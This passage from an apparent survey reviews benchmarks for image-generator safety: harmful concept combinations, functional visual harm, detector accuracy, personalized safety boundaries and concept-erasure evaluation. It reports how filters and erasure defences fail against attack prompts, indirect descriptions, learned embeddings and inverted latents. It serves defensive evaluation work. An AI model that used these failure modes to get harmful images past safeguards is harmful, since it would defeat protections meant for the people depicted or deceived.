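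Li and colleagues took prompts from five public collections and removed duplicates. They then had three language models sort the prompts into categories, and kept a label only if all three agreed. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with about 94% of the labels. Requiring all three models to agree makes the labels reliable, but it probably discards borderline prompts, which are the hardest for a filter to classify. About 70,000 prompts remained, of which 2,669 form the test. Only 50 of those concern identity documents, compared with about 300 for each of the other tasks in the table.

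The breadth does reveal differences between categories that a narrower test would miss. HunyuanDiT, an open generator, returned safe images for 88% of the sexual prompts, the second-best result among twelve models, but for only 38% of the illegal activity prompts, the worst result. Erasure was similarly uneven. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD raised the share of safe images from 39% to 73% for sexual content but only from 43% to 46% for violence.

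The judge was ImageGuard, a detector that Li and colleagues trained on 68,000 images labelled by people. Its agreement with human labels on toxicity had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It makes enough mistakes that small differences between models mean little.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have barely explored misinformation, including deepfakes. T2I-RiskyPrompt, a 2026 benchmark, also arranges its risks in a hierarchy. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that both sets still cover only explicitly unsafe content, and so miss harm that arises from combining two safe concepts.

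### Harmless things that become harmful together

A religious symbol and an everyday object may each be harmless, and yet a picture that joins them can be an insult to believers. Write $F=1$ for safe and $F=0$ for unsafe, $G$ for the generator, and $v_1\oplus v_2$ for two concepts in one scene. Zhang and colleagues study cases where

$$F(v_1)=1,\qquad F(v_2)=1,\qquad F\bigl(G(v_1\oplus v_2)\bigr)=0$$

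Listing either concept alone would block many legitimate pictures. A developer could list the pair instead, but 1,000 everyday concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A new meme can also turn a pair that was harmless last month into a slur.

Zhang and colleagues built the test by having a language model play people of different ages, faiths and occupations and propose pairs of concepts. Experts kept 51 pairs in six categories, the largest of which was hate and discrimination, with 14. After automatic filtering and checks by three annotators, the researchers had 5,851 prompts that combine both concepts in a pair and 11,702 that contain only one. They added 500 prompts that combine concepts harmlessly. Ten text-only models each drew one image per prompt, producing about 58,000 images for the harmful combinations and about 121,000 for the two kinds of control.

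The controls matter because a model that can't draw two things in one picture will look safe. Zhang and colleagues count an image as a failure only if it is harmful and contains both concepts, so the failure rate splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{failure})=P(\text{both drawn})\times P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{both drawn})$$

The failure rate is 0.486 × 0.853, or about 41%, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.994 × 0.991, or about 98%, for Flux. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 had drawn both concepts as often as Flux (99.4% of the time instead of 48.6%), its failure rate would have been about 85%, so most of its apparent safety comes from failing to draw both concepts. The harmless combinations support this, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both concepts in only 58% of those images, compared with 99% for Flux. When a prompt contained just one concept, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew it 83% of the time.

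Flux's score is somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts from which Flux had already drawn the intended concepts. But the trend doesn't depend on Flux, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4 both failed on more than 90% of the prompts. In a smaller test with 510 prompts, the commercial generator GPT Image 2 failed on 84%. The team scored all the results with a classifier it had trained itself, and concedes that such a classifier can only approximate cultural context.

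Existing image filters missed many of the harmful combinations that Flux had drawn. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged none of them, a nudity detector flagged 0.6%, and broader image classifiers flagged between 21% and 53%. The best single filter, which checks the prompt instead of the picture, caught 83%. Combining it with Q16 raised that to 92%.

Those two figures are less impressive than they look because the test set contained nearly twelve harmful items for every safe one. Even a filter with many false alarms would have high precision on such a set. The published recall, precision and accuracy imply that the prompt filter flagged about 35% of the safe items.

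Training image classifiers on harmful combinations helps, but less when the combinations are new. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers on half of their data and tested them on the other half, which contained new prompts for the same pairs. The classifiers caught 91% and 85% of the harmful images, up from 21% and 25%. When the test pairs were absent from the training data, they caught 68% and 70%. The classifiers evidently learned something general about harmful combinations, but part of the gain came from familiarity with particular pairs. Judging from the first classifier's scores on the new pairs, about half the images it flagged were harmless.

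Erasure is poorly suited to this problem because the concepts it would have to remove are legitimate. Zhang and colleagues tried nine methods on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, for ten of the pairs. The most effective one reduced failures from 77% to 55%, but much of that reduction came from leaving concepts out of the images. The share of images with both concepts fell from 81% to 61%, and 87% of those were harmful, compared with 94% before. The edited model also drew unrelated concepts less reliably, in 71% of cases instead of 89%.

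Combinations may be so hard to catch because, in CLIP's embedding space, the harmful pictures lay near or between the harmless elements they combined and did not form their own cluster. A filter like Latent Guard, which measures how close a prompt is to a list of harms, would probably struggle to detect them.

### Harm from what a picture does

Functional visual harm needs neither a harmful thing nor a harmful combination in the picture. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, introduced the term and sorted such harm by the job the picture does:

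- Action enablement helps a viewer understand, plan or carry out something harmful.
- Evidence fabrication produces a false record, credential or piece of proof.
- Interface simulation imitates a digital conversation or the state of a platform.
- Authority mimicry makes a misleading claim look as if an institution or a professional stands behind it.
- Persuasive packaging promotes harmful content to a particular audience.

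A second classification, by subject, has ten domains: physical hazards and violence, chemical and biological risks, self-harm and substance misuse, medical misguidance, financial fraud, forged identities and credentials, cyber and platform abuse, disinformation, hate and extremism, and sexual exploitation. Several of these also appear in older lists, but the functions are new. They matter because the same subject can cause different harm in a diagram, a certificate or a poster.

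Four agents running on the language model GPT-5.4 planned the coverage, designed scenarios, wrote prompts and reviewed them. Five people then independently judged each surviving prompt, and at least four had to approve it. They considered, among other things, whether the request had a clear harmful objective rather than just touching on a sensitive topic. Of 750 candidates, 669 passed. These are unevenly spread, with action enablement and authority mimicry the most common functions and medical misguidance the largest domain.

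Zhu and colleagues gave all 669 prompts to 11 generators from OpenAI, Google, xAI, ByteDance and the Wan team. Three multimodal models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) scored every image from 1 to 5 on several measures. Consistency is how well the image matches the prompt, regardless of safety. Harm realisation is how fully the image contains the harmful content the prompt asked for. Usability is how well the unedited image would serve the harmful purpose. A false record visibly labelled "training example" might score high on harm realisation and low on usability.

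| Generator | Refused (%) | Consistency | Harm realisation | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38 | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59 | 4.55 | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05 | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99 | 4.33 | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84 | 4.39 | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54 | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.69 | 4.01 | 3.93 | 3.67 |
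| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54 | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94 | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90 | 3.79 | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45 | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

The generators refused 2.45% of the prompts on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, 36 of 669. The mean harm realisation score was 4.46, and the mean usability score works out to about 3.87.

The high realisation scores overstate how dangerous some of the images are. The instructions for writing the prompts called for placeholders instead of dangerous procedures or usable credentials, and an image could score 5 for realisation by reproducing the placeholder. A generator that let such a prompt through might still have refused a more specific one. Usability is probably the better guide, and it is lower for every model.

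Usability also varied with the function, from 3.57 for fabricated evidence to 4.09 for persuasive packaging. This may be because a forged record works only if its fields agree with one another, while a poster can work with one readable claim. For harm realisation, the averages per function run from 4.50 to 4.63, which doesn't fit the lower overall mean of 4.46, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from small differences between functions.

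Across the 11 models, better generators did more harm. Consistency had a rank correlation of 0.96 with harm realisation and 0.95 with usability. This agrees with the finding about combinations, but in both studies the link is partly built into the measures. An image with garbled text can neither match its prompt nor deceive anyone, and the same three judges gave all the scores in FVH-Bench. The correlation does show that refusals and other safeguards did little to offset the growth in ability.

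Zhu and colleagues checked the automatic scores by having three people rate each of 300 images. Rank correlations between human and automatic scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, and the average difference was 0.20 to 0.35 points. The sample was chosen to cover the whole range of scores, which tends to raise correlations, so agreement on the many high-scoring images may well be weaker.

A separate experiment tested whether images are more useful than text alone. Five trained raters scored 100 generated images and plain-text versions of the same requests, in two sessions a week apart. The images scored higher for all five functions, with the largest gaps for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces. The scores are the raters' opinions of how useful the material looks. The experiment didn't measure whether the images deceived anyone, and the prompts don't reflect how often people make such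 requests.

### Detectors and false alarms

Since the generators rarely refused, a service would have to detect these images after generating them. Zhu and colleagues tested detectors on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 benign ones with similar formats, such as guides, notices and interfaces.

| Detector | Harmful images flagged (%) | Benign images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
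| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6 | 0 |
| ImageGuard | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, with the prompt | 43.0 | 0 |
| Shieldstral | 44.0 | 0 |
| General policy, Qwen3-VL | 49.8 | 0 |
| General policy, GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 0 |
| Condition by condition, Qwen3-VL | 80.4 | 0 |
| Condition by condition, GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 0 |

The first six rows show dedicated safety detectors. ShieldGemma 2 flagged benign images about as often as harmful ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart here. ImageGuard, which Li and colleagues trained on T2ISafety's categories, missed four in five harmful images, even though those categories include counterfeiting and identity documents. Llama Guard 4 did much better when given the prompt as well as the image, presumably because the prompt made the purpose clearer than the image did.

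The last four rows use general-purpose models. Under the "general policy", the model gets one instruction that covers the ten domains and makes a single judgement. The condition-by-condition method asks narrower questions. For each function $f$ it checks three things about an image $x$: whether the relevant content is there ($C_{f,1}$), whether the harm is substantive ($C_{f,2}$), and whether the visual presentation supports that harm ($C_{f,3}$). It also checks for an exception $E_f$, a benign context that neutralises the harm. The verdict is

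$$\text{unsafe}(x)=\bigvee_{f=1}^{5}\bigl[C_{f,1}(x)\wedge C_{f,2}(x)\wedge C_{f,3}(x)\wedge\neg E_f(x)\bigr]$$

The image is unsafe if at least one function meets all three conditions and no exception applies. This check averages 1.57 model calls per image instead of one, and it raised detection by about 30 percentage points with either model.

Although there were no false alarms in 200 benign images, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05). If a service makes a million images and one in a thousand is harmful, the best detector would catch about 908 of the 1,000 harmful images and could wrongly flag up to 15,000 of the rest. The benign images were also easy cases, because reviewers had made sure that they contained no deceptive claims. A fraud-awareness leaflet that reproduces a scam message would be a harder test.

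This method still depends on a list, but of purposes rather than contents. Such a list may well stay useful for longer, because a new topic can serve an old purpose. The experiment doesn't show whether it does, since all the harmful images came from the same five functions that the method checks for. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, which may have given it an advantage as a detector, but the similar gain with Qwen3-VL suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

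### When people disagree about what is harmful

Even a complete list of harmful concepts would not suit everyone, because people disagree about what belongs on it. Lei and colleagues point out that a medical educator needs accurate anatomy that a generic filter might block, while a parent may want a much stricter filter. They propose Personalized Safety Alignment, which gives one generator a different safety boundary for each user.

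They treated seven of Sage's ten categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda) as matters of preference and kept the other three (illegal content, infringement of intellectual property and political content) under a universal rule. They then simulated 1,000 users by sampling attributes such as age, religion and health, and used a language model to infer which of the seven categories each user would plausibly ban.

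For each harmful concept there is a pair of images, a harmful one $x^h$ and a safe version of the same scene $x^s$. When the prompt asks for the concept, the preferred image $x^+$ and the rejected image $x^-$ depend on the user:

$$(x^+,x^-)=\begin{cases}(x^s,x^h)&\text{if the user bans the concept}\\(x^h,x^s)&\text{if the user allows it}\end{cases}$$

A language model turns the user's profile into an embedding, and a small added network feeds it into the denoiser through a second cross-attention operation, beside the one for the prompt. Only this added network learns. Its training loss is

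$$L=-\log\sigma(-k\,\Delta_u),\qquad \Delta_u=\bigl[\ell_\theta(x^+)-\ell_{\theta_0}(x^+)\bigr]-\bigl[\ell_\theta(x^-)-\ell_{\theta_0}(x^-)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the error in estimating the noise for that image, prompt and user, $\theta_0$ is a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k$ is a positive weight. The loss falls as $\Delta_u$ becomes more negative, which happens when the error shrinks more on the preferred image than on the rejected one.

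On SDXL, NudeNet and Q16 together flagged 58% of the original model's images for Sage's test prompts. With the new method, they flagged 39% under the most permissive of five user profiles and 9.6% under the strictest. With SafetyDPO, a defence that sets the same boundary for every user, they flagged 46.5% after training on the same data. The most permissive profile describes an adult who bans only non-consensual content, so the drop from 58% to 39% suggests that the new method also suppresses content this user would allow.

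Under a stricter measure, an image passes only if it contains nothing from the user's banned categories and still shows any allowed content that the prompt requested. 68% of images passed, and 65% passed for users who weren't in the training data. The best alternative, in which a language model rewrote the prompt to suit the user before SafetyDPO generated the image, reached 57% and 54%. The same language model inferred the users' preferences and judged the images, although its judgments matched those of human experts on 84% of a sample.

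Personalisation still needs a list. In an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of the suppression came from users' lists of banned and allowed categories. A broader classifier flagged 78.5% of the original model's images. This fell to 51% after training with only the users' personal attributes, 29% with only their category lists, and 27% with both.

The method was also weaker on harmful concepts missing from its training data, though it still reduced harmful outputs. It produced harmful images in 35.2% of those cases, compared with 85.5% for the original model and 12.4% for the method on concepts it was trained on. Unsafe subspaces are similarly weaker outside the categories used to define them.

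Lei and colleagues acknowledge that some harms should not depend on preference. They recommend a "universal safety floor" for material such as child sexual abuse images, with personal settings only above it. They also warn that guessing people's sensitivities from their religion or health can turn into stereotyping, and say that real services should let users choose their own settings. Their tests with simulated users can't rule out stereotyping, because a language model supplied the preferences and nobody asked actual Buddhists or people with depression what they wanted to see.

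People disagree about which content should be blocked for every user. Viewers can decide which pictures to look at, but they can't consent on behalf of the person in a picture or someone it will deceive. They also usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed. By that reasoning, hateful images of a group seem poorly suited to personal preference, since the viewer who allows them is seldom the one they harm. Lei and colleagues nevertheless leave hate to the user and put political content under the universal rule, though a political cartoonist might want the reverse.

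## What should a test of a defence measure?

Most papers on concept erasure test a defence in two steps. The researchers put the concept's name in a prompt and count how often the concept still appears. Then they generate pictures from ordinary captions, usually from the COCO photo collection, and check that FID and CLIPScore have hardly changed.

The second step barely separates good methods from bad ones. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, applied 11 erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how much of the original model's CLIPScore each one kept. Ten kept at least 96%, while SDD, a fine-tuning method, kept between 34% and 40%. The first step covers only one name for the concept, typed as text, and records only a yes or no for each picture.

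### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing "cat" from an image generator should not affect its images of tigers. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark that checks this with over 100 concepts. They are linked in four ways: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of one group (goldfish and guppy) and things people mention in pairs (sun and moon).

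They tested ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn, Receler and MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten images per prompt. Receler adds small trained modules to the denoiser and uses adversarial prompts in training. MACE fine-tunes cross-attention using images of the unwanted concept.

A classifier based on CLIP then produced three percentages: how often the erased concept still appears ($e$), how often it appears when the prompt uses a synonym such as "kitten" ($g$), and how often a neighbour appears when the prompt requests it ($s$). The overall score is their harmonic mean, with the first two reversed so that higher is better:

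$$H=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-e}+\dfrac{1}{100-g}+\dfrac{1}{s}}$$

The first four columns below are for objects that look alike, and the last is for artists.

| Method | Erased concept, by name ($e$) | By synonym ($g$) | Neighbours ($s$) | Overall ($H$) | Neighbouring artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 16.0 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 49.3 | 61.0 |
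| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 77.6 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 69.8 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 69.9 | 27.4 |

Four of the methods lost about 20 percentage points on the neighbours. UCE lost almost nothing, but the erased object still appeared in 42% of images when the prompt named it. Receler has the best overall score for objects but the worst for artists (41.0), because removing one painter's style badly damaged similar styles. The benchmark also contains some explicit concepts, for which Amara and colleagues report results for three of the methods. Of these, Receler scored best on concepts that look alike, and UCE scored best on groups and pairs.

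The classifier only checks whether the right thing is in the picture. For a more detailed check, Amara and colleagues used Gecko, a question-based score much like TIFA. One prompt described a tiger on a rock with mountains and a blue sky behind it. After MACE erased "cat", the picture kept the mountains and the sky but had no tiger. On prompts about concepts that should have survived, the average Gecko score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. Eleven people from the researchers' institution also compared pictures from before and after erasure. They mostly preferred the originals and found fewer distortions in them.

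Adding tigers and panthers to the list of concepts that the method must keep made the big cats look better, though still not as good as before. As the list grew, however, the erased cat began to reappear. A test therefore needs to measure, on the same model, how well the method removes the erased concept and how well it preserves the others, because a developer can otherwise improve either one at the other's expense.

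### Other descriptions of the same thing

People rarely describe what they want in a single word. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, organised their Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE) as a tree of 79 everyday objects in 11 broad classes, such as vehicles and furniture. A prompt can give an object a size, a colour and a material, each with three possible values or none. Each object therefore has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and the benchmark has 5,056 in total.

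If a method erases "car", every sort of car should disappear and everything else in the tree should remain. Without erasure, the generator drew the requested object in about 92% of images. Six methods reduced that rate to between 23% (RECE) and 34% (SPM, a small add-on meant to act only on prompts close to the erased concept) for objects that should have disappeared, and to between 53% (SPM) and 67% (UCE) for objects that should have remained.

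The second result is far worse than CLIPScore suggested in Fuchi and Takagi's test, where UCE, ESD, SPM and MACE all kept at least 98% of their score. Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts. Most COCO captions have little to do with the erased concept, while SEE includes many closely related concepts, and Saha and colleagues found the worst damage on these.

Narrower terms often defeated the erasure of a broad one. After a method had erased "vehicle", a test of that word alone would have suggested success, but prompts for particular vehicles still produced one in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 classes, the erased class still appeared in at least 80% of images with every method. The lowest figures, 57% to 62%, were for household objects.

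The benchmark also measures a side effect that other tests would miss, which Saha and colleagues call attribute leakage. Given a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with "couch" erased may draw a blue plant. The second object wrongly took on the first one's attribute in 35% of the original generator's images, and in 52% (UCE) to 61% (SPM) after erasure. These rates were measured using CLIP, which is weak at matching attributes to objects, but three models that answer questions about pictures gave nearly the same numbers.

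The attention maps suggest that erasing an object can shift the attention for its attributes to another object. In one example, erasing "bench" moved the attention for "wooden" from the bench to a bird, and the picture contained a wooden bird. Counting benches or birds would not reveal this problem.

### More methods and more kinds of harm

Cars and couches are convenient to test because models can recognise them reliably. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied nudity, violence and horror instead, with 13 defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used I2P and three smaller sets of prompts. Their main measure is the proportion of harmful images that a defence removes:

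$$\text{EP}=\frac{N_0-N}{N_0}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of harmful images from the original model and $N$ the number from the defended one. A negative value means that the defence made things worse.

The choice of theme greatly changes the result. On the I2P prompts, ESD, UCE and MACE each removed 64% or 65% of nude images, so they would look equal in a test limited to nudity. For violence, ESD removed 18%, UCE 65% and MACE 57%. For horror, ESD removed 2% and UCE 5%, while MACE produced 14% more horror images than the original model. Chen and colleagues suggest that horror is harder to erase because it depends more on mood and atmosphere than on particular objects. They left out hate and extremism because people would disagree too much about which images qualify.

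A developer who picks test prompts for their offensive language may also make the test easier. An automatic service rated how offensive each prompt was, and three people labelled the images that the undefended generator made from them. The most offensive prompts produced harmful images only 26% of the time, compared with roughly half for the milder ones. Many of the offensive prompts were opinions that described nothing in particular.

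Chen and colleagues compared the defences overall by having each one suppress all three themes at once, usually from a list of 14 words. The table shows seven of the defences. FID is calculated using 10,000 COCO captions, and lower is better.

| Defence | Harmful images removed, ordinary prompts (%) | Harmful images removed, attack prompts (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strongest setting | 91.8 | 96.1 | 33.4 |
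| AdvUnlearn | 70.6 | 94.0 | 22.2 |
| SLD, medium setting | 58.4 | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| MACE | 33.5 | 85.0 | 51.2 |
| UCE | 26.1 | 45.6 | 33.7 |
| SPM | 5.5 | 5.8 | 19.4 |
| ESD | 5.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 |

Each erasure model had only one theme to remove for the attack prompts, so the two columns are better for comparing ranks than absolute scores. MACE ranks fourth of these seven on ordinary prompts and third on attack prompts, but its pictures match harmless captions worst, with a CLIPScore of 16.4 where the other reported scores are above 23. ESD has the best FID and removes the least harm. Chen and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn as the most robust method, although the strongest setting of SLD did slightly better in their own figures. They prefer AdvUnlearn in high-risk settings because anyone who runs an open model can switch SLD off.

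ESD's poor results reflect the task as much as the method. It removed 72% of nude images from I2P when "nudity" was the only word to erase, but 6% of harmful images when it had to erase all 14 words. Chen and colleagues kept the settings its inventors recommend, and they suspect that ESD needs different settings for each concept. UCE's results also depend on the task. It did the least damage to neighbouring concepts in both EraseBench and SEE, which erased everyday concepts, but it has one of the worst FIDs here, where it had 14 words to remove. A test should therefore use a list of words as long as the one the developer intends to deploy.

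The study also measures selectivity, which is the proportion of exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals that a defence removed minus the proportion of other body parts, such as feet and armpits, that it removed. SLD at its medium setting scored highest, at 12 percentage points. SalUn, which learns from both safe and unsafe images, scored −6, so it removed a larger proportion of other body parts than of the parts it was meant to remove. The score means little by itself, because a defence that removed nothing and one that removed every human body would both score zero.

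### Inputs other than text

Many people use a generator to edit a photograph, or to draw a particular object or person from a few example pictures. Some editing tools work backwards from the photograph to a noisy starting point, called an inverted latent. To draw from example pictures, the software turns them into a learned embedding, which then works like a new word in the prompt. Neither input has to contain the name of an erased concept.

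*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler with all three kinds of input, on ten everyday classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object. "Outside access" means that the tester prepared the input on an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion, without access to the erased model. For inverted latents, the table shows results for the most difficult setting.

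| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Attack prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, outside access | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, white-box access | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted latent, outside access | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent, white-box access | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

With white-box access to inverted latents, erasure had almost no effect compared with the undefended model, which drew the object 96% of the time from ordinary text. Receler's adversarial training worked well against attack prompts and embeddings from outside, but it didn't help much when the input came from a picture. Erasure apparently left the model with most of its ability to draw the object.

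The results for inverted latents are somewhat less alarming than they look. The starting noise already encodes a picture of the object, so a user who gets an aeroplane back has mostly recovered a picture they already had. That is a smaller failure than producing a new harmful picture from a sentence. The failure would matter more in an editing service, where someone could upload a photograph of a real person and alter it, but Weng and colleagues didn't test harmful edits or any harmful concept.

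The same paper also proposes a repair that finds the part of the picture linked to the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise during generation. In the most difficult setting, this reduced the rates to 35% for ESD, 42% for Receler and 54% for UCE, all still well above the rates for ordinary text.

### Safe pictures and broken ones

According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026), the problem with the grey-square model and its perfect attack success rate also arises in practice. The paper found that NudeNet and Q16, the usual judges, often classify meaningless noise as safe. A defence that ruins the picture can therefore score as well as one that puts clothes on a naked figure.

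They replace the yes-or-no verdict with four labels: safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. The last label covers pictures that have lost the subject of the prompt, for instance when no recognisable person is left after the removal of nudity. The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes both images and text. The "safety rate" is the share of pictures labelled safe or partial. These are the results for nudity on 79 Ring-A-Bell attack prompts, in per cent:

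| Defence | Full violation | Not relevant | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 3.8 | 45.6 |
| UCE | 49.4 | 3.8 | 46.8 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 31.6 | 11.4 | 57.0 |
| ESD | 13.9 | 7.6 | 78.5 |
| SAFREE | 11.4 | 5.1 | 83.5 |
| EBSG (Kil and colleagues' own method) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 96.2 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 45.6 | 54.4 |

None of RECE's 79 pictures was a full violation, but 36 of them had nothing to do with the request, and its safety rate is only nine points above that of the undefended model. Two earlier studies had ranked ESD and RECE in opposite orders under the MMA-Diffusion attack. With the new labels, the rates of full violation under that attack were 24% for ESD and 16% for RECE, much closer together than in either of those studies.

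Irrelevant pictures arguably should not count against a defence. A person who sends an attack prompt for nudity and gets a meaningless image has not been harmed, a refusal would also have given them nothing, and few legitimate users would type such a prompt. The "irrelevant" label is best understood as a warning that the model may also fail on requests that deserve a good answer, which only harmless prompts close to the forbidden concept can test.

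The safety rate is also flawed, because it counts partial violations as successes. Kil and colleagues introduced the partial-violation label to avoid penalising mild images too heavily, but for some content even a partial violation is unacceptable. Reporting all four shares would be better than combining them into one rate.

Twenty people labelled a sample of the images to check the judge. Agreement was 83% overall and ranged from 93% for sexual content to 70% for harassment. Yes-or-no detectors also make errors, and a finer scale doesn't eliminate them.

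Kil and colleagues apply the same idea to the defence itself. Their method, EBSG, divides a broad concept into smaller ones, such as blood and weapons within violence, and gives each a safe alternative. During generation, it steers only the affected parts of the picture, each towards its own alternative. On 420 of the I2P prompts most likely to give harmful images, EBSG raised the average safety rate from 35% to 74%. With the smaller concepts merged back into one, the rate was 68%, so more than four fifths of the gain didn't depend on the finer division.

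### A test that needs only prompts and pictures

Most of these tests were designed by people who could open up the model. Fuchi and Takagi wrote their protocol, EraseEval, for black-box access, and it should work with any type of generator. It has three criteria:

- The model should still follow the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept. A request for a photo of Elon Musk, for example, should give a photo of some other person.
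- The concept should not return when a prompt describes it without naming it.
- Unrelated concepts should survive.

For the first criterion, a language model writes captions for the pictures from before and after erasure, and $M_1$ measures how similar the captions are. For the second, $M_2$ compares the pictures directly. With $t$ and $t'$ for the embeddings of the two captions and $v$ and $v'$ for those of the two pictures,

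$$M_1=\lambda\cos(t,t'),\qquad M_2=\lambda\cos(v,v')$$

where $\lambda$ is 0 if both the captioning model and a separate detector find the erased concept, and 1 otherwise. The third criterion has two scores, $M_3$ for the share of CLIPScore that survives and $M_4$ for a measure of realism similar to FID. The final score is the geometric mean:

$$M=\sqrt[4]{M_1M_2M_3M_4}$$

The geometric mean gives a method a low overall score if it fails badly on any one criterion. When ESD erased artists' styles, its four scores were 0.95, 0.18, 1.00 and 1.00. Their ordinary average is 0.78, but their geometric mean is 0.64. SDD got zero overall because its realism score was zero, even though it had the best $M_2$ for artists' styles.

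The methods were weakest against indirect descriptions. For styles, all 11 scored at least 0.93 when the prompt named the artist, but between 0.18 and 0.58 when it only described the work. Celebrities and copyrighted characters were harder to bring back with indirect descriptions. The low scores for styles may exaggerate the problem, because removing a painter's style ought to change the whole picture, which lowers the similarity between the two versions even when the erasure succeeds.

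The protocol is cheap, at about $30 in fees for the whole study. But all four of Fuchi and Takagi's scores depend on comparing the erased model with the original, and an auditor of a commercial service normally has access only to the defended version. The auditor could still use the detector to check whether a concept appears, but couldn't measure how much the safeguard had changed the model.

### Which aspects go untested together

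The table shows which aspects each study measured. "Partly" means that a study covered only a small part of the question.

| Aspect | Amara and colleagues | Saha and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Weng and colleagues | Kil and colleagues | Fuchi and Takagi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring concepts | Yes | Yes | Partly (body parts) | No | No | No |
| Synonyms, narrower terms or indirect descriptions | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
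| Attributes that move to other objects | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Several kinds of harmful content | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attack prompts | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learned embeddings and inverted latents | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Irrelevant pictures in place of the erased concept | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The largest gap is the lack of more searching tests on harmful content. Attribute leakage and inputs other than text were each tested in only one study, and both used only everyday objects. It is therefore unknown whether erasing gore makes blood appear elsewhere in a picture, or how often a learned embedding brings back violence that was supposed to have been erased. The studies with the widest range of harmful content provide little evidence about damage to neighbouring concepts, which a surgeon or a war historian would notice first.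 They also all use fixed sets of prompts, whereas a determined attacker can keep searching until something works.

All six studies also rely mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Saha and colleagues got similar results on versions 1.5 and 2.1, but those versions are closely related to 1.4. Kil and colleagues provide better evidence because they also tested Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. The figures are average safety rates on I2P.

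| Defence | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 41.2 |
| UCE | 33.8 | 48.6 |
| RECE | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| SAFREE | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| EBSG | 73.6 | 65.0 |

SAFREE scores far above RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but slightly below it on the newer model. Its gain over the undefended model shrinks from about 20 points to 7, while UCE goes from slightly worse than no defence to somewhat better. EBSG ranks first on both models, although its inventors also designed the scoring. A ranking from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is thus a poor guide to choosing a defence for a newer model.

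The kinds of failure are more likely than the rankings to carry over to newer generators, since these still depend on text embeddings that place related concepts close together. Failure rates may well change, because generators that follow prompts more faithfully will reveal more of a weak defence's failures.

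## How much usefulness do safer generators lose?

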